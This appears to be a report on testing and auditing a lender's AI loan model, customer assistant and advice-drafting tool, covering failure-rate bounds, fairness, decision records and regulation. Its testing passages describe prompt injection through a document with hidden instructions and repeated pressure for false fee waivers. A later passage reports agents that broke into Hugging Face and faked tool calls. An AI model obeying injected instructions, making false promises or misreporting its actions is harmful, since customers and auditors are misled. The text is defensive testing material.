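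The team should report the two sets separately, because an assistant that fails 4% of the hard cases will not necessarily fail 4% of customers. The developers should not see either set before the test, since they could correct those particular answers without improving any others.

The best test cases for the loan model are applications made after the period its training data covers. If the model was trained on applications from 2022 to 2024, the lender can test it on applications from 2025, when interest rates and wages had changed. Statisticians call this out-of-time testing.

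### What 3,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose the assistant completes 3,000 realistic conversations without a serious failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If each conversation is an independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is close to 3 ÷ *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

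If a system passes all 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its serious failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At 20,000 conversations a month, that is compatible with up to about 20 serious failures a month. Each failure in the test raises the bound.

| Serious failures in 3,000 tests | 95% upper bound | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 32 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 42 |

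The lender would need 60,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to one failure a month. At six minutes each, reading them would take 6,000 hours, compared with 300 hours for the original 3,000. Having the account system insert payment dates would be far cheaper.

A pass mark of zero failures also rejects some good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.02%, or four failures a month, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. The lender may accept that risk for serious harms, but it should not keep retesting a failed assistant until it passes. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the fixes between attempts don't lower that rate, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

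The value of these tests depends on how closely the test conversations resemble real ones. Teams often ask a language model to write their test customers, who then tend to spell correctly and raise one problem at a time. Real customers send half a sentence, change the subject and assume that the assistant remembers last week's call. If the assistant fails mainly with customers like these, good results with simulated customers provide very little evidence about its failure rate after release.

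The tests must also be independent of each other. If the team wrote 100 scripts and reworded each one 30 times, all 30 versions of a script might pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests give only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, or 600 failures a month.

Failure rates for small groups of customers need to be calculated separately. Suppose 2% of conversations, or 400 a month, come from customers in arrears. A realistic test set of 3,000 conversations contains about 60 of these. If all 60 pass, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is still 5%, or 20 customers a month. Testing 1,000 such conversations without a failure would lower the bound to about one customer a month. When most of the serious harm falls on a small group, the lender gains more from extra tests on that group than from a larger general sample.

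The person or program that marks the transcripts can miss failures too. If an automated marker detects only 70% of failures, 3,000 conversations with none detected provide as much evidence as 2,100 would with a perfect marker, and the bound rises to 29 failures a month. The team can estimate the marker's detection rate by including transcripts with known failures.

### Loan decisions

An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious problem in one group of applicants. Suppose the lender tests the model on 4,500 past borrowers who repaid, of whom 4,000 were employees and 500 were self-employed. The model would have refused 320 of the employees (8%) and 75 of the self-employed (15%). Overall it would have refused 8.8%, which is within the 10% limit, but the rate for the self-employed is more than six points above the overall rate, so the model fails the group test.

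The seven-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about three points at the 95% level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 self-employed borrowers, the margin would be about ten points, and the lender could not tell whether the gap was due to chance. It should then record the test as inconclusive for this group rather than as a pass.

The lender can do the same calculation for sex, age, ethnicity and disability if it has the data. Lenders often lack this data, and in some places the law restricts collecting it. The lender can still test for differences by region, type of employment or length of credit history, but these are imperfect substitutes.

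The lender also has to choose what to equalise, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. In the following example, a score means the same thing in both groups, because in each group 90% of people with high scores would repay and 50% of people with low scores would. The lender refuses everyone with a low score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with high scores | 800 | 400 |
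| People with low scores, all refused | 200 | 600 |
| People who would repay | 820 | 660 |
| People who would repay but are refused | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong refusal rate | 12% | 45% |

A developer could truthfully report that the score is equally accurate for both groups, even though a good borrower in group B is almost four times as likely to be refused. Setting a separate cut-off for each group might be unlawful discrimination. A better remedy is to find information, such as a record of rent payments, that helps identify good borrowers with low scores. Before seeing the results, the lender should decide which measure will determine whether the system passes, and it should report the other as well.

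Repayment records exist only for applicants the old process approved. The lender can ask experienced underwriters to assess a sample of refused applications without seeing the old decision or the model's score. Their judgements are less reliable than repayment records, but much better than ignoring these applicants.

Finally, testers should check the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Regulation B, a US rule on equal access to credit, requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons when it refuses an application. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an article on a compliance blog, recommends sampling refusals and comparing the stated reasons with the factors that determined the decision. Before release, the lender can do this by editing copies of the application files and scoring them again. If a letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, but doubling the income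 barely changes the score, the stated reason is wrong.

### The customer assistant

Customers often push for a promise, so testers should too. A tester might write, "So you'll waive the fee if I pay by Friday, right?" and then repeat the question twice with growing irritation. An assistant that correctly refuses the first time may agree later, so the test has to continue for several turns.

Many complaints do not contain the word "complaint", such as "I've rung three times and nobody has fixed this". The 400 complaint cases should include plenty of messages like that, and some in which the complaint follows a routine question about a balance.

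Vulnerable customers may reveal their situation indirectly. A tester could mention a hospital stay while asking to move a payment date, or write in short, confused sentences. The assistant passes if it recognises the need for help and hands the conversation to a member of staff.

An assistant could pass these tests by handing almost every conversation to a person, so the lender also needs a limit on unnecessary handovers. The lender planned for 5% of conversations to be handed over, which takes two staff. If the assistant hands over 15%, the lender needs six. Without the extra staff, customers in difficulty will wait in the same queue as customers with simple questions, such as what the opening hours are.

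### Disclosure of another person's data

The lender can test whether the assistant reveals one customer's data to another by inventing customers whose records contain words that appear nowhere else. A tester logs in as one of these customers and tries to obtain another's data. The tester might claim to be the other customer's husband, ask for the records of everyone with the same surname, or upload a document containing hidden instructions to open another file. The team then searches the replies and the system's logs for the unique words, since the assistant may have read a record without showing it.

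The calculation for 3,000 conversations estimates failures among typical customers, so it does not apply to an attacker, who will keep trying until one wording works. A thousand failed attempts would not prove that the next will fail. The lender should therefore also test the access control directly, by using one customer's credentials to request another customer's record from the data store. If the store rejects every such request, no wording can make the language model fetch the record with those credentials.

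### Investment recommendations

Testers can check the drafting tool with pairs of invented clients who differ in one important respect. Two clients might have the same age, income and savings, but one already holds most of their money in a single property company. If the tool recommends the same property fund to both, it has probably ignored the existing investments. The team should also run each file several times, because an adviser cannot rely on a tool that recommends bonds on one run and shares on the next for the same file.

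Two qualified advisers should judge each draft separately, and a third should settle any disagreements. Frequent disagreement suggests that the firm has no clear standard of suitability to test against.

Explanations need a separate test. The team can remove the client's name from a draft and ask an adviser to match the explanation to one of five client files. If the adviser cannot, the explanation is too generic. Testers should also trace each factual claim to a source and count an invented fund charge as a failure, even if the recommendation is otherwise sound.

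### The reviewer and the system together

A better model can lead to worse decisions if reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a loan model recommends 3,000 refusals, 5% of them are wrong, and officers catch 60% of the errors. Then 60 wrong refusals reach applicants. A new model recommends the same number of refusals and only 3% are wrong, but its reasons are so well written that officers catch only 20% of the errors. Now 72 wrong refusals reach applicants, even though the new model would pass a test on its own.

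The lender should test the new model and the officers together before release. It can give officers the screen and workload they will have in practice, add seeded cases, and randomly assign files to officers working with the new model, the old model or no model. It should then compare the final decisions, including correct refusals that officers overturn by mistake.

The trial is also the time to test the off switch. A manager presses it on a busy afternoon, and the team counts how many refusal letters would still have gone out. The number may be higher than expected if letters are already waiting in another company's printing system.

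### Challenge, decision and limited release

The risk function should see the test plan before testing begins, while it can still object to the cases or the pass marks. It should add hidden test cases, re-mark a sample of the transcripts without seeing the original marks, and have the power to delay the release. If it receives only a finished report a week before launch, it can do little more than comment.

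The record of the release decision should name the version, the permitted uses, the conditions and the people who approved it. For the assistant, the conditions might be that it converses only in English, gives refunds of no more than $20 and does not discuss hardship arrangements. An executive may release a system that missed a pass mark, but the record should give that person's name and reasons.

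One condition should usually be a limited release. The lender can begin with a silent trial, in which the system processes real cases but its output has no effect. The lender could then send a random 5% of conversations, or 1,000 a month, to the assistant. Staff can read them all the same day and correct any mistakes, with the reading taking about 100 hours a month. If there were no serious failures in three months, the lender would have another 3,000 conversations without one, this time with real customers.

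The lender should choose customers for the trial at random. Volunteers are likely to be confident with technology and forgiving of errors, and they may include few people in arrears. The lender also needs to decide beforehand what will stop the trial, such as one disclosure of another person's data or two false promises in a month.

A limited release reveals less about the loan model, because borrowers take months or years to repay, and the lender cannot tell in the first weeks whether the model picked the right ones. In that time the lender can still find missing data, unexpected refusal rates and reviews that take longer than planned.

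### The US banking guidance

US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, as Bulletin 2026-13. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation means checking the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. Validation generally happens before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the regulators consider it sound practice to disclose the model's limitations to the people they affect, and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

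The revised guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in arranging it. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year and suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their work. The new version has no fixed cycle and much less detail on independence. This lets banks with good validators focus on the models that matter most, but it also removes some instructions that were useful to banks with weak ones.

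The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC, the third regulator involved, words this more carefully in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), promising no criticism for non-compliance "alone". A footnote in the guidance explains that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

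The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The example lender is probably far smaller, since its 7,000 approvals a month would add up to about $670 million in loans a year if its average loan is $8,000. The guidance could still be relevant, because the regulators make an exception for smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

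Because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, it could apply to the lender's loan model but not to its assistant or drafting tool. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly, but criticizes the regulators for removing them without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI.

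In April, the OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, would come "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have been published by early December.

Other documents have partly filled the gap. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, and described it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework covers testing and independent challenge, and classifies risk by consequences, autonomy and human oversight rather than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced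 model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance generally excludes simple rules-based software too, so a bank that tested only what that guidance covers could overlook both systems.

The OCC's supervisory framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it shows banks what examiners may look for, such as a document written before deployment that states what the system may do, which data it can reach and when a person must suspend it. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

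### Testing duties in the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Before putting a system on the market, they must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the accuracy levels and how it measured them. The Act sets no minimum figure, so a provider has to justify its own.

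The Act and the US guidance differ in coverage as well as force. The Act classifies a system by its purpose, while the US guidance depends partly on the technology. A credit-scoring system built on a language model would be high-risk in the EU but outside the April guidance in the United States. The lender's assistant and drafting tool, as described so far, fall outside both the high-risk category and the guidance, although they need the same careful testing.

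Articles 9 and 15 place duties on the provider, whose test results may not apply to the lender's customers. A provider might truthfully declare 94% accuracy after testing its model mostly on salaried applicants in Germany. A lender in Ireland could infer very little from that figure about the model's accuracy for self-employed builders. Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups where appropriate, so the lender should ask for those figures and then test the model on its own past applications.

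## Keeping records an auditor can check

Months after a release, an internal auditor, regulator or judge may have to assess a decision that the system influenced, usually with no prior knowledge of the case. A record is good enough if someone in that position could use it to reconstruct the decision and see who could have changed the result.

A firm's own account of its checks is a poor substitute for records. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of British organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The ICO's recruitment findings are a reason to check such answers against records.

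### Evidence that a control worked

A lender can use its policy, training slides and a screenshot of the review page as evidence that it designed a control requiring a loan officer to consider every refusal. These records don't show that an officer considered any particular application.

Firms often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The article instead recommends documenting a named reviewer, that person's authority, the events that trigger intervention, an escalation route and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of these items show only how oversight is designed, so they would not reveal that a reviewer with full authority had never opened a file.

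To find out whether the control operated, an auditor should trace review records to refusal letters and also trace letters to records. Only tracing from the letters can reveal a refusal that nobody reviewed. If the example lender sent 3,000 refusal letters in a month and holds 2,940 review records, 60 applicants may have received a refusal that no officer saw. A computer can match the two lists in a few seconds, but an auditor can read only a sample of the records. If 60 randomly chosen records are all complete, up to about 5% of the month's records, or about 150, could still be incomplete.

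Complete records can also be uninformative. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a firm followed its process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate. In one example, a fraud system sends payments for review if they score 0.75 or more. A payment scores 0.72, goes through, and turns out to be fraudulent. If the log contains only the score, an investigator cannot tell whether the model scored the payment badly or the firm set the threshold too high.

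### One declined application

Suppose the example lender refuses an applicant who asked for $8,000. Five months later she complains that it ignored her second job, and the auditor finds this record:

> Application 58213. Score 412. Decline recommended. Reviewed L. Brandt 10:39. Approved. Letter sent.

"Approved" presumably means that Brandt approved the refusal, though it could mean that Brandt approved the loan. The auditor cannot tell how far 412 was below the cut-off, whether the lender had the second payslip at the time, or whether Brandt had the authority to grant the loan. Scoring the application again does not help, because the lender has since updated the model. The new version gives a score of 436, and the difference could be due to the update or to a document that arrived later.

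A better record of the same decision would look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for application 58213 |
|---|---|
| Input | Application form, two payslips, three months of bank statements. Monthly income used by the model: $2,900 |
| Versions | Model 4.2, cut-off 430, lending policy of 1 February, review instructions 6 |
| Output | Score 412, decline. Main reason: income too low for the repayments. Would pass with $300 more a month |
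| What the officer saw | Review screen 7. Opened the form, the first payslip and the statements, but not the second payslip |
| Time | Opened 10:21, decided 10:39 |
| Authority | L. Brandt could grant loans of up to $10,000 alone |
| Action and reason | Refused. "One job, $2,900 a month, can't afford the repayments" |
| What the customer was told | Letter sent at 5 pm, copy attached. Gave insufficient income as the reason and explained how to ask for another review |

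The auditor opens the second payslip and finds $400 a month from a weekend job, more than the $300 that would have changed the recommendation. The model and Brandt both missed this income, and Brandt could have granted the loan.

The decision was wrong, but the record was good because it let a stranger find the mistake within minutes. The lender can now search for other refusals by model 4.2 in which nobody opened a second payslip. With only the first kind of record, it would have to reread all 15,000 refusals from five months, which would take 5,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

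Some decisions pass between several people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually capture inputs, outputs, times and model versions but leave out when authority passed to someone else, where oversight took place and who was responsible for the final decision. If Brandt had sent the file to a manager, the record would need to show when the manager took over and what Brandt had recommended.

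For the customer assistant and the drafting tool, the versions should include the lender's instructions to the language model and the policy pages or product documents it used. The lender also has to save each output word for word, because the same request may produce a different answer next time. Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer, but a customer without one depends on the company's transcript. For investment recommendations, the lender should keep the tool's draft beside the version the adviser signed to show what the adviser changed.

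### The file for the whole system

Decision records make sense only alongside a file on the system itself. The ICO's audit toolkit for AI is a useful model for that file. It is one of nine toolkits in a framework that the regulator launched in October 2024, each with a tracker for firms to assess their own compliance (National Law Review, *UK ICO Launches New Data Protection Audit Framework*, 2024). The ICO mostly audits organisations that agree to it, but its *A guide to AI audits* notes that it can also compel an audit.

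An older control list for the ICO's auditors sets out each control with its purpose, the risk if it is missing, the signs that it exists and the documents that would prove it. The suggested documents for system changes include change logs and records of past upgrades and patches. Those for senior oversight include minutes of meetings at which managers discussed data privacy.

In its web guidance *Governance and accountability in AI*, the ICO asks firms to complete a data protection impact assessment before they start processing, have senior management sign it off, track the risks in a register, run internal audits, and log every change and release. For human review, it asks firms to log overrides with the reasons for them and record what reviewers considered. It also expects firms to train reviewers and give them a manageable caseload.

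The lender's file could contain eight records. An auditor learns most by comparing them with something else.

| Record | What it shows | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Purpose, owner, supplier, current version | The lender pays for an AI tool that is not in the inventory |
| Risk assessment | Possible harms and the control for each | Its date is later than the launch |
| Test results | Cases, pass marks, failures | The lender tested version 4.1 and runs 4.2 |
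| Approval | Permitted uses, conditions, who agreed | The limit is $20, but the accounts contain a $35 refund |
| Training and caseloads | Who was ready to review, and how much they had to do | One officer decided 120 cases in a day |
| Override log | Outputs that officers changed, with reasons | Overrides stop in August |
| Change log | What changed, when, and who approved it | The supplier's release notes list an update that the log lacks |
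| Incident log | What went wrong, who was affected, what the lender did | Complaints about false promises, but no incidents |

An inventory matters because nobody can audit a system they do not know about. APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses. The British government's *AI Management Essentials tool* describes a fuller "AI system record" that also gathers technical documents, risk assessments and data records.

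The ICO's toolkit covers data protection, so the lender has to add to it. A firm could satisfy every item without evidence that its investment recommendations suit the clients who receive them.

### What the law requires and for how long

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system.

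Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match, so it has no equivalent list for a loan model. *ComplianceAtlas (2026)*, a proposed system for finding gaps in compliance, checks logs for a system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator, risk flags and a link to the system's version. These fields are sensible for a lender, but Article 12 does not list them.

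Researchers disagree about whether a purely technical log satisfies the recording duty in Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that it does not when people and AI decide together. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings (2026)* accepts that such a log may satisfy part of the duty. It bases the need for a fuller record on Article 14 instead, because a firm cannot show that oversight was possible from a log that does not capture it. The second reading fits the text better, because the drafters required reviewers' identities in only one kind of log. The lender needs the fuller record under either reading.

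The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of their financial records. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions (2026)* points out that those records were not designed to trace the causes of an AI system's decision, so they may lack the detail a lender needs.

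Several other rules apply to one or more of the lender's systems.

| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| AI Act: automatic logs | Six months, or the period in financial services law |
| AI Act: provider's technical documentation | Ten years |
| Colorado: deployer's proof of compliance | Three years after the decision |
| US Regulation B: a consumer's loan application, the information used to evaluate it and the reasons given | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
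| US Securities and Exchange Commission: investment advisers' required records | Generally five years |
| EU's MiFID II: recorded calls and messages about client orders | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks |

The lender has to keep each record for the longest period that applies to it, which in Colorado is at least three years for a refusal. The Colorado General Assembly's Act also lets a refused applicant ask for the system's name, version number and developer, so the lender needs to know which version scored each person. The SEC's rule covers written communications about advice, including the recommendation a client receives. It is less clear whether the rule covers an AI draft that the adviser rejected, but that draft may be the best evidence that the adviser used their own judgment.

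The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is too short for most disputes. The applicant in the example complained after five months, so a lender that kept only the minimum would have deleted its evidence a month later. The Uber drivers' complaint led to a fine six years after they filed it. A provider that keeps its technical documentation for ten years but deletes its logs after six months could explain to an investigator how it built the system, but would have no logs showing what the system did.

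### Keeping logs without hoarding personal data

Under the GDPR, an organisation must limit personal data to what it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If the lender copied every application into its logs for three years, it would hold 360,000 sets of payslips and bank statements, and one breach could expose them all. Nearly all of them would duplicate documents the lender already stores elsewhere.

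The log can instead contain a reference to each document and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the document that would be different if anyone altered the document. The auditor retrieves the original and checks that it still matches the fingerprint. This check works only while the original exists, so the lender must give the document and the log the same deletion date.

The lender can also replace names with codes and store the key separately. The ICO recommends this for datasets, along with encrypting them, limiting access by job role, and recording who looked at what and why. The same measures suit logs, which can be as revealing as the datasets. Coded records are still personal data as long as somebody has the key.

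Different records can have different retention periods. Colorado requires only records that are reasonably necessary to show compliance, such as version identifiers, change logs and records of measures to reduce risk. None of these needs to contain a customer's name. The lender might delete ordinary conversations about opening hours after a few weeks, keep refusals for three years and keep the model's version history for longer. Solozobov proposes a similar scheme with light, sampled and full records. Whatever the schedule, the lender must be able to suspend deletion for one customer as soon as a complaint or investigation begins.

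Decision records are also a form of staff monitoring. The entry for application 58213 shows how long Brandt spent on the file and which documents Brandt did not open. The lender should tell officers what it records, restrict who can use the data and keep it out of performance targets. Otherwise, officers will learn to leave every document open on the screen without reading it.

### Terms to agree with suppliers

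The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs only if the logs are under their control, and a lender that rents a model may control very few. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that when a decision passes through several outside services, there may be no single company that holds the whole record. The contract should therefore give the lender its own copy of the logs, in a format it can read without the supplier's software.

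The ICO's *Contracts and third parties* asks for terms that allow audits, set accuracy targets and require help with data breaches. It also expects firms to check compliance during the contract, because an unused audit right produces no evidence. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to inspect a large supplier, in which case it could settle for an independent auditor's report and permission to run its own tests.

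The lender needs more precise terms for notice of model changes than the law supplies. Under Colorado's Act, a developer must tell deployers about material updates "within a reasonable time", and may use public release notes if it also alerts each deployer directly. That notice could arrive after the change. The lender should ask for about 30 days' warning, a version number with every output, and the option to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

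Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a lender, to tell the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident. A supplier that discovers a fault at one bank should have an equally firm duty to tell its other customers within a set number of hours and to list the affected versions.

The ICO also asks for a clause that makes the supplier delete or return all personal information when the contract ends, unless the law requires the supplier to keep it. Deletion protects customers, but it could destroy the only record of three years of decisions. The lender should export and check the logs before it lets the supplier delete anything.

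Good records can also affect how much each company pays. In a Colorado discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer, and a contract cannot shift liability for a company's own violation. A log showing who chose the cut-off and who knew about a defect could determine that division. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), a law firm's summary for employers, advises them to make sure their contracts give them the information the Act requires.

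### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A supplier may answer requests for evidence with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To award the certificate, an outside body checks that the organisation has and uses the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits that the standard requires. The certificate has some value because a company without those processes is less likely to notice its own mistakes.

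The certificate is not a finding that any one system is accurate, fair or lawful. The certifying body looks at a sample of the organisation's work, which may not have included the system the lender is buying. That system may also fall outside the certificate's scope, for instance if the certificate covers the supplier's recruitment software and a different team built the loan model. The lender should ask for the scope statement, a list of the supplier's controls, and the test results for the version it will use.

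*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act (2025)* maps operational logs, version control and the history of models and datasets to clauses of the standard. A firm can use this mapping to organise its files by where each record belongs in the management system, but an auditor still has to open the files to check that the records are there.

### How records mislead

Brandt's record shows 18 minutes between opening the file and deciding, but Brandt may have been on the phone for part of that time. Durations are more useful for exposing a bad review than for proving a good one, because nobody can check three months of bank statements in 20 seconds, but a reviewer can leave them open for 20 minutes without reading them. Solozobov concedes that the paper's detailed records cannot distinguish a real override from a ceremonial one, so the lender also needs the catch rate from seeded cases.

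Written reasons can be just as uninformative. If the same sentence appears in 400 refusals, officers are probably pasting it. If the software fills in the reason from the model's output and the officer only clicks "save", the record contains the model's explanation under the officer's name. The log should show whether the officer typed the reason or accepted a suggestion.

Reasons written later are more dangerous because they are often better written. After a complaint, an employee could give the file to a language model and ask why the lender refused the loan. The answer would be fluent and consistent with the documents, but it would be a new argument for the refusal, not evidence of what Brandt thought at 10:39. The lender should lock the officer's reason at the time of the decision. Anyone may add an explanation afterwards, with their name and the date.

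Technical protection against tampering has limits too. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose digitally signed records for the work of AI coding agents. They work for JFrog, a software company, and report no results from using the design. They say a signature proves that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record could still be false or incomplete, and the signature does not stop anyone from deleting it. Numbering the records in sequence helps reveal deletions, because a missing number shows that a record is gone.

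The log of an AI agent's actions should not come only from the agent itself. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The reviewers found faked tool calls, the requests an agent uses to operate other software, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If the lender's assistant writes that it has refunded a customer's $15 fee, the auditor should look for the payment in the account system.

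## How continuous assurance differs from one-off approval

A lender gives one-off approval when it decides to start using an AI system, and it needs continuous assurance to decide whether to keep using it. Good records let an auditor reconstruct past decisions, but the lender cannot tell from records alone whether it should still be using the system.

| | One-off approval | Continuous assurance |
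|---|---|---|
| Subject | One version of the system, with the documents and customers of the test period | The live system, with its current version, documents, customers and reviewers |
| Evidence | Tests, papers and interviews from one period | Repeated measurements, logs, complaints and cases that people read |
| How long the conclusion holds | Until something relevant changes, which nobody may notice | Until the next measurement, and only for what the firm measures |
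| Who acts on it | The executive who decides on the release | The system's owner, who has to correct, restrict or stop it |
| How it fails | The system or its surroundings change while the approval stays on file | The firm measures the wrong thing, or nobody acts on a bad result |

Continuous assurance can rely on periodic checks. The lender could total the assistant's refunds every hour and read a batch of conversations every week. Comparing loan repayments with the model's predictions more often than once a month would achieve little, because borrowers take months to fall behind.

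### How an approval expires unnoticed

Suppose the lender approved its assistant and its loan model in January, on good evidence. Both approvals are still in force in September, but the facts behind them may have changed.

The supplier may have replaced the language model. In a sponsored post for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, the training company QA gives such updates as one reason an assessment goes out of date. QA sells courses, but the problem is real. A new version might write more warmly but also agree to waive a fee when a customer asks for the third time. No error message would appear, because the assistant would be working normally.

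The lender's own policies change too. The lender might cut the period for disputing a fee from 90 days to 60, and update its website but not the copy of the policy that the assistant reads. The system would be unchanged, but its answer of 90 days, which passed the January test, would now be wrong.

Customers can suffer more errors even if the assistant doesn't change. Say it makes a serious mistake in 2% of conversations about arrears and 0.1% of the rest. In January, 400 of its 20,000 conversations are about arrears, and it makes about 28 serious mistakes. If a recession raises the number of arrears conversations to 1,200 and the total stays the same, it makes about 43, and those affecting people in arrears triple from eight to 24.

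Reviewers may also become less careful over time. Loan officers who caught 60% of the model's errors in January may catch only 30% by September, after a colleague has left and the queue has grown. If the model wrongly recommends 60 refusals a month, the number that reach applicants rises from 24 to 42.

A change log would record the new language model and perhaps the new policy, but not customers falling into arrears or officers getting tired.

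### APRA's letter of 30 April 2026

APRA addressed its letter to every firm it regulates, but its evidence came only from the large firms it examined in late 2025. Its main criticism is that assurance has not kept up with the scale, speed and complexity of AI. It found that firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, and that few had continuous validation or monitoring that could promptly detect drift, bias, failures or broken controls.

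The letter also describes how firms got into this position. They tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and had weak controls after launch, including over monitoring, changes and the retirement of old systems. Different teams handled cybersecurity, privacy, purchasing and model risk, and their separate checks did not necessarily assess the whole system. Boards were keen on AI's benefits, but many lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management. APRA thought they relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

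Security had also fallen behind. Firms had not adapted their identity and access management systems for AI agents, and the volume of AI-written software was straining their controls on new releases. Some staff used AI tools in ways the rules did not allow, and firms often relied on written policy or later detection instead of technical blocks that would have prevented this. Few firms had robust plans for losing a critical AI supplier or had tested switching to another.

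APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set its direction, and to decide in advance what will trigger action, so that the firm responds promptly when a system does not work as intended. Executives should assign responsibility for each system from design to retirement, involve people in high-risk decisions, and have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. Risk functions and internal auditors need the skills and tools to assess AI themselves. Firms should assess risks before launch and throughout a system's life, and monitor each system continuously in proportion to how critical its use is. In judging this, they should consider the model's purpose and limits, how well anyone can explain its output, and the possible effect on customers. The lender would therefore monitor its loan model much more closely than a tool that sorts incoming post.

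The letter creates no new rules. In its media release, APRA said that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" but expected significant improvement. But the existing prudential standards already apply, and APRA threatens in the letter to strengthen supervision and, where appropriate, take enforcement action against firms that fail to control AI risks. On 21 May, APRA (2026) announced that it had intensified its oversight of the industry, partly because of AI. By November, two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated, according to John Lonsdale of APRA, quoted in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026).

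The letter is limited as evidence because it names no firms and gives no number for "few". But a supervisor can demand documents and interviews that an outside researcher would never get, and it had no obvious reason to make the industry it supervises look worse than it is.

### Turning a requirement into a measurement

APRA tells firms to monitor continuously but does not specify a method. ETSI, a European standards body, has published one in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). A conformity assessment is a judgement on whether a product or system meets specified requirements. The document describes how software can repeat most of that assessment automatically while the system is in use.

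Following ETSI's method is voluntary. ETSI presents it as a way to meet the intent of the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require the method, but ETSI expects that future European standards probably will. The organisation being assessed is typically the provider, but the method would also suit a deployer such as the lender.

The firm first collects every requirement that applies to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. Where they conflict, binding law comes first. The firm then sorts the requirements into quality dimensions, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias. For each dimension it lists the risks, and for each risk it writes a measurable requirement with a metric, a limit and a frequency. It has to justify the limit by the system's intended use and document how uncertain the measurement is, including the measuring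 tool's errors if that tool contains AI.

One of the specification's two invented examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff.

| Step | Support-ticket assistant |
|---|---|
| Sources | The GDPR's rule on data protection by design and the AI Act's rule on robustness |
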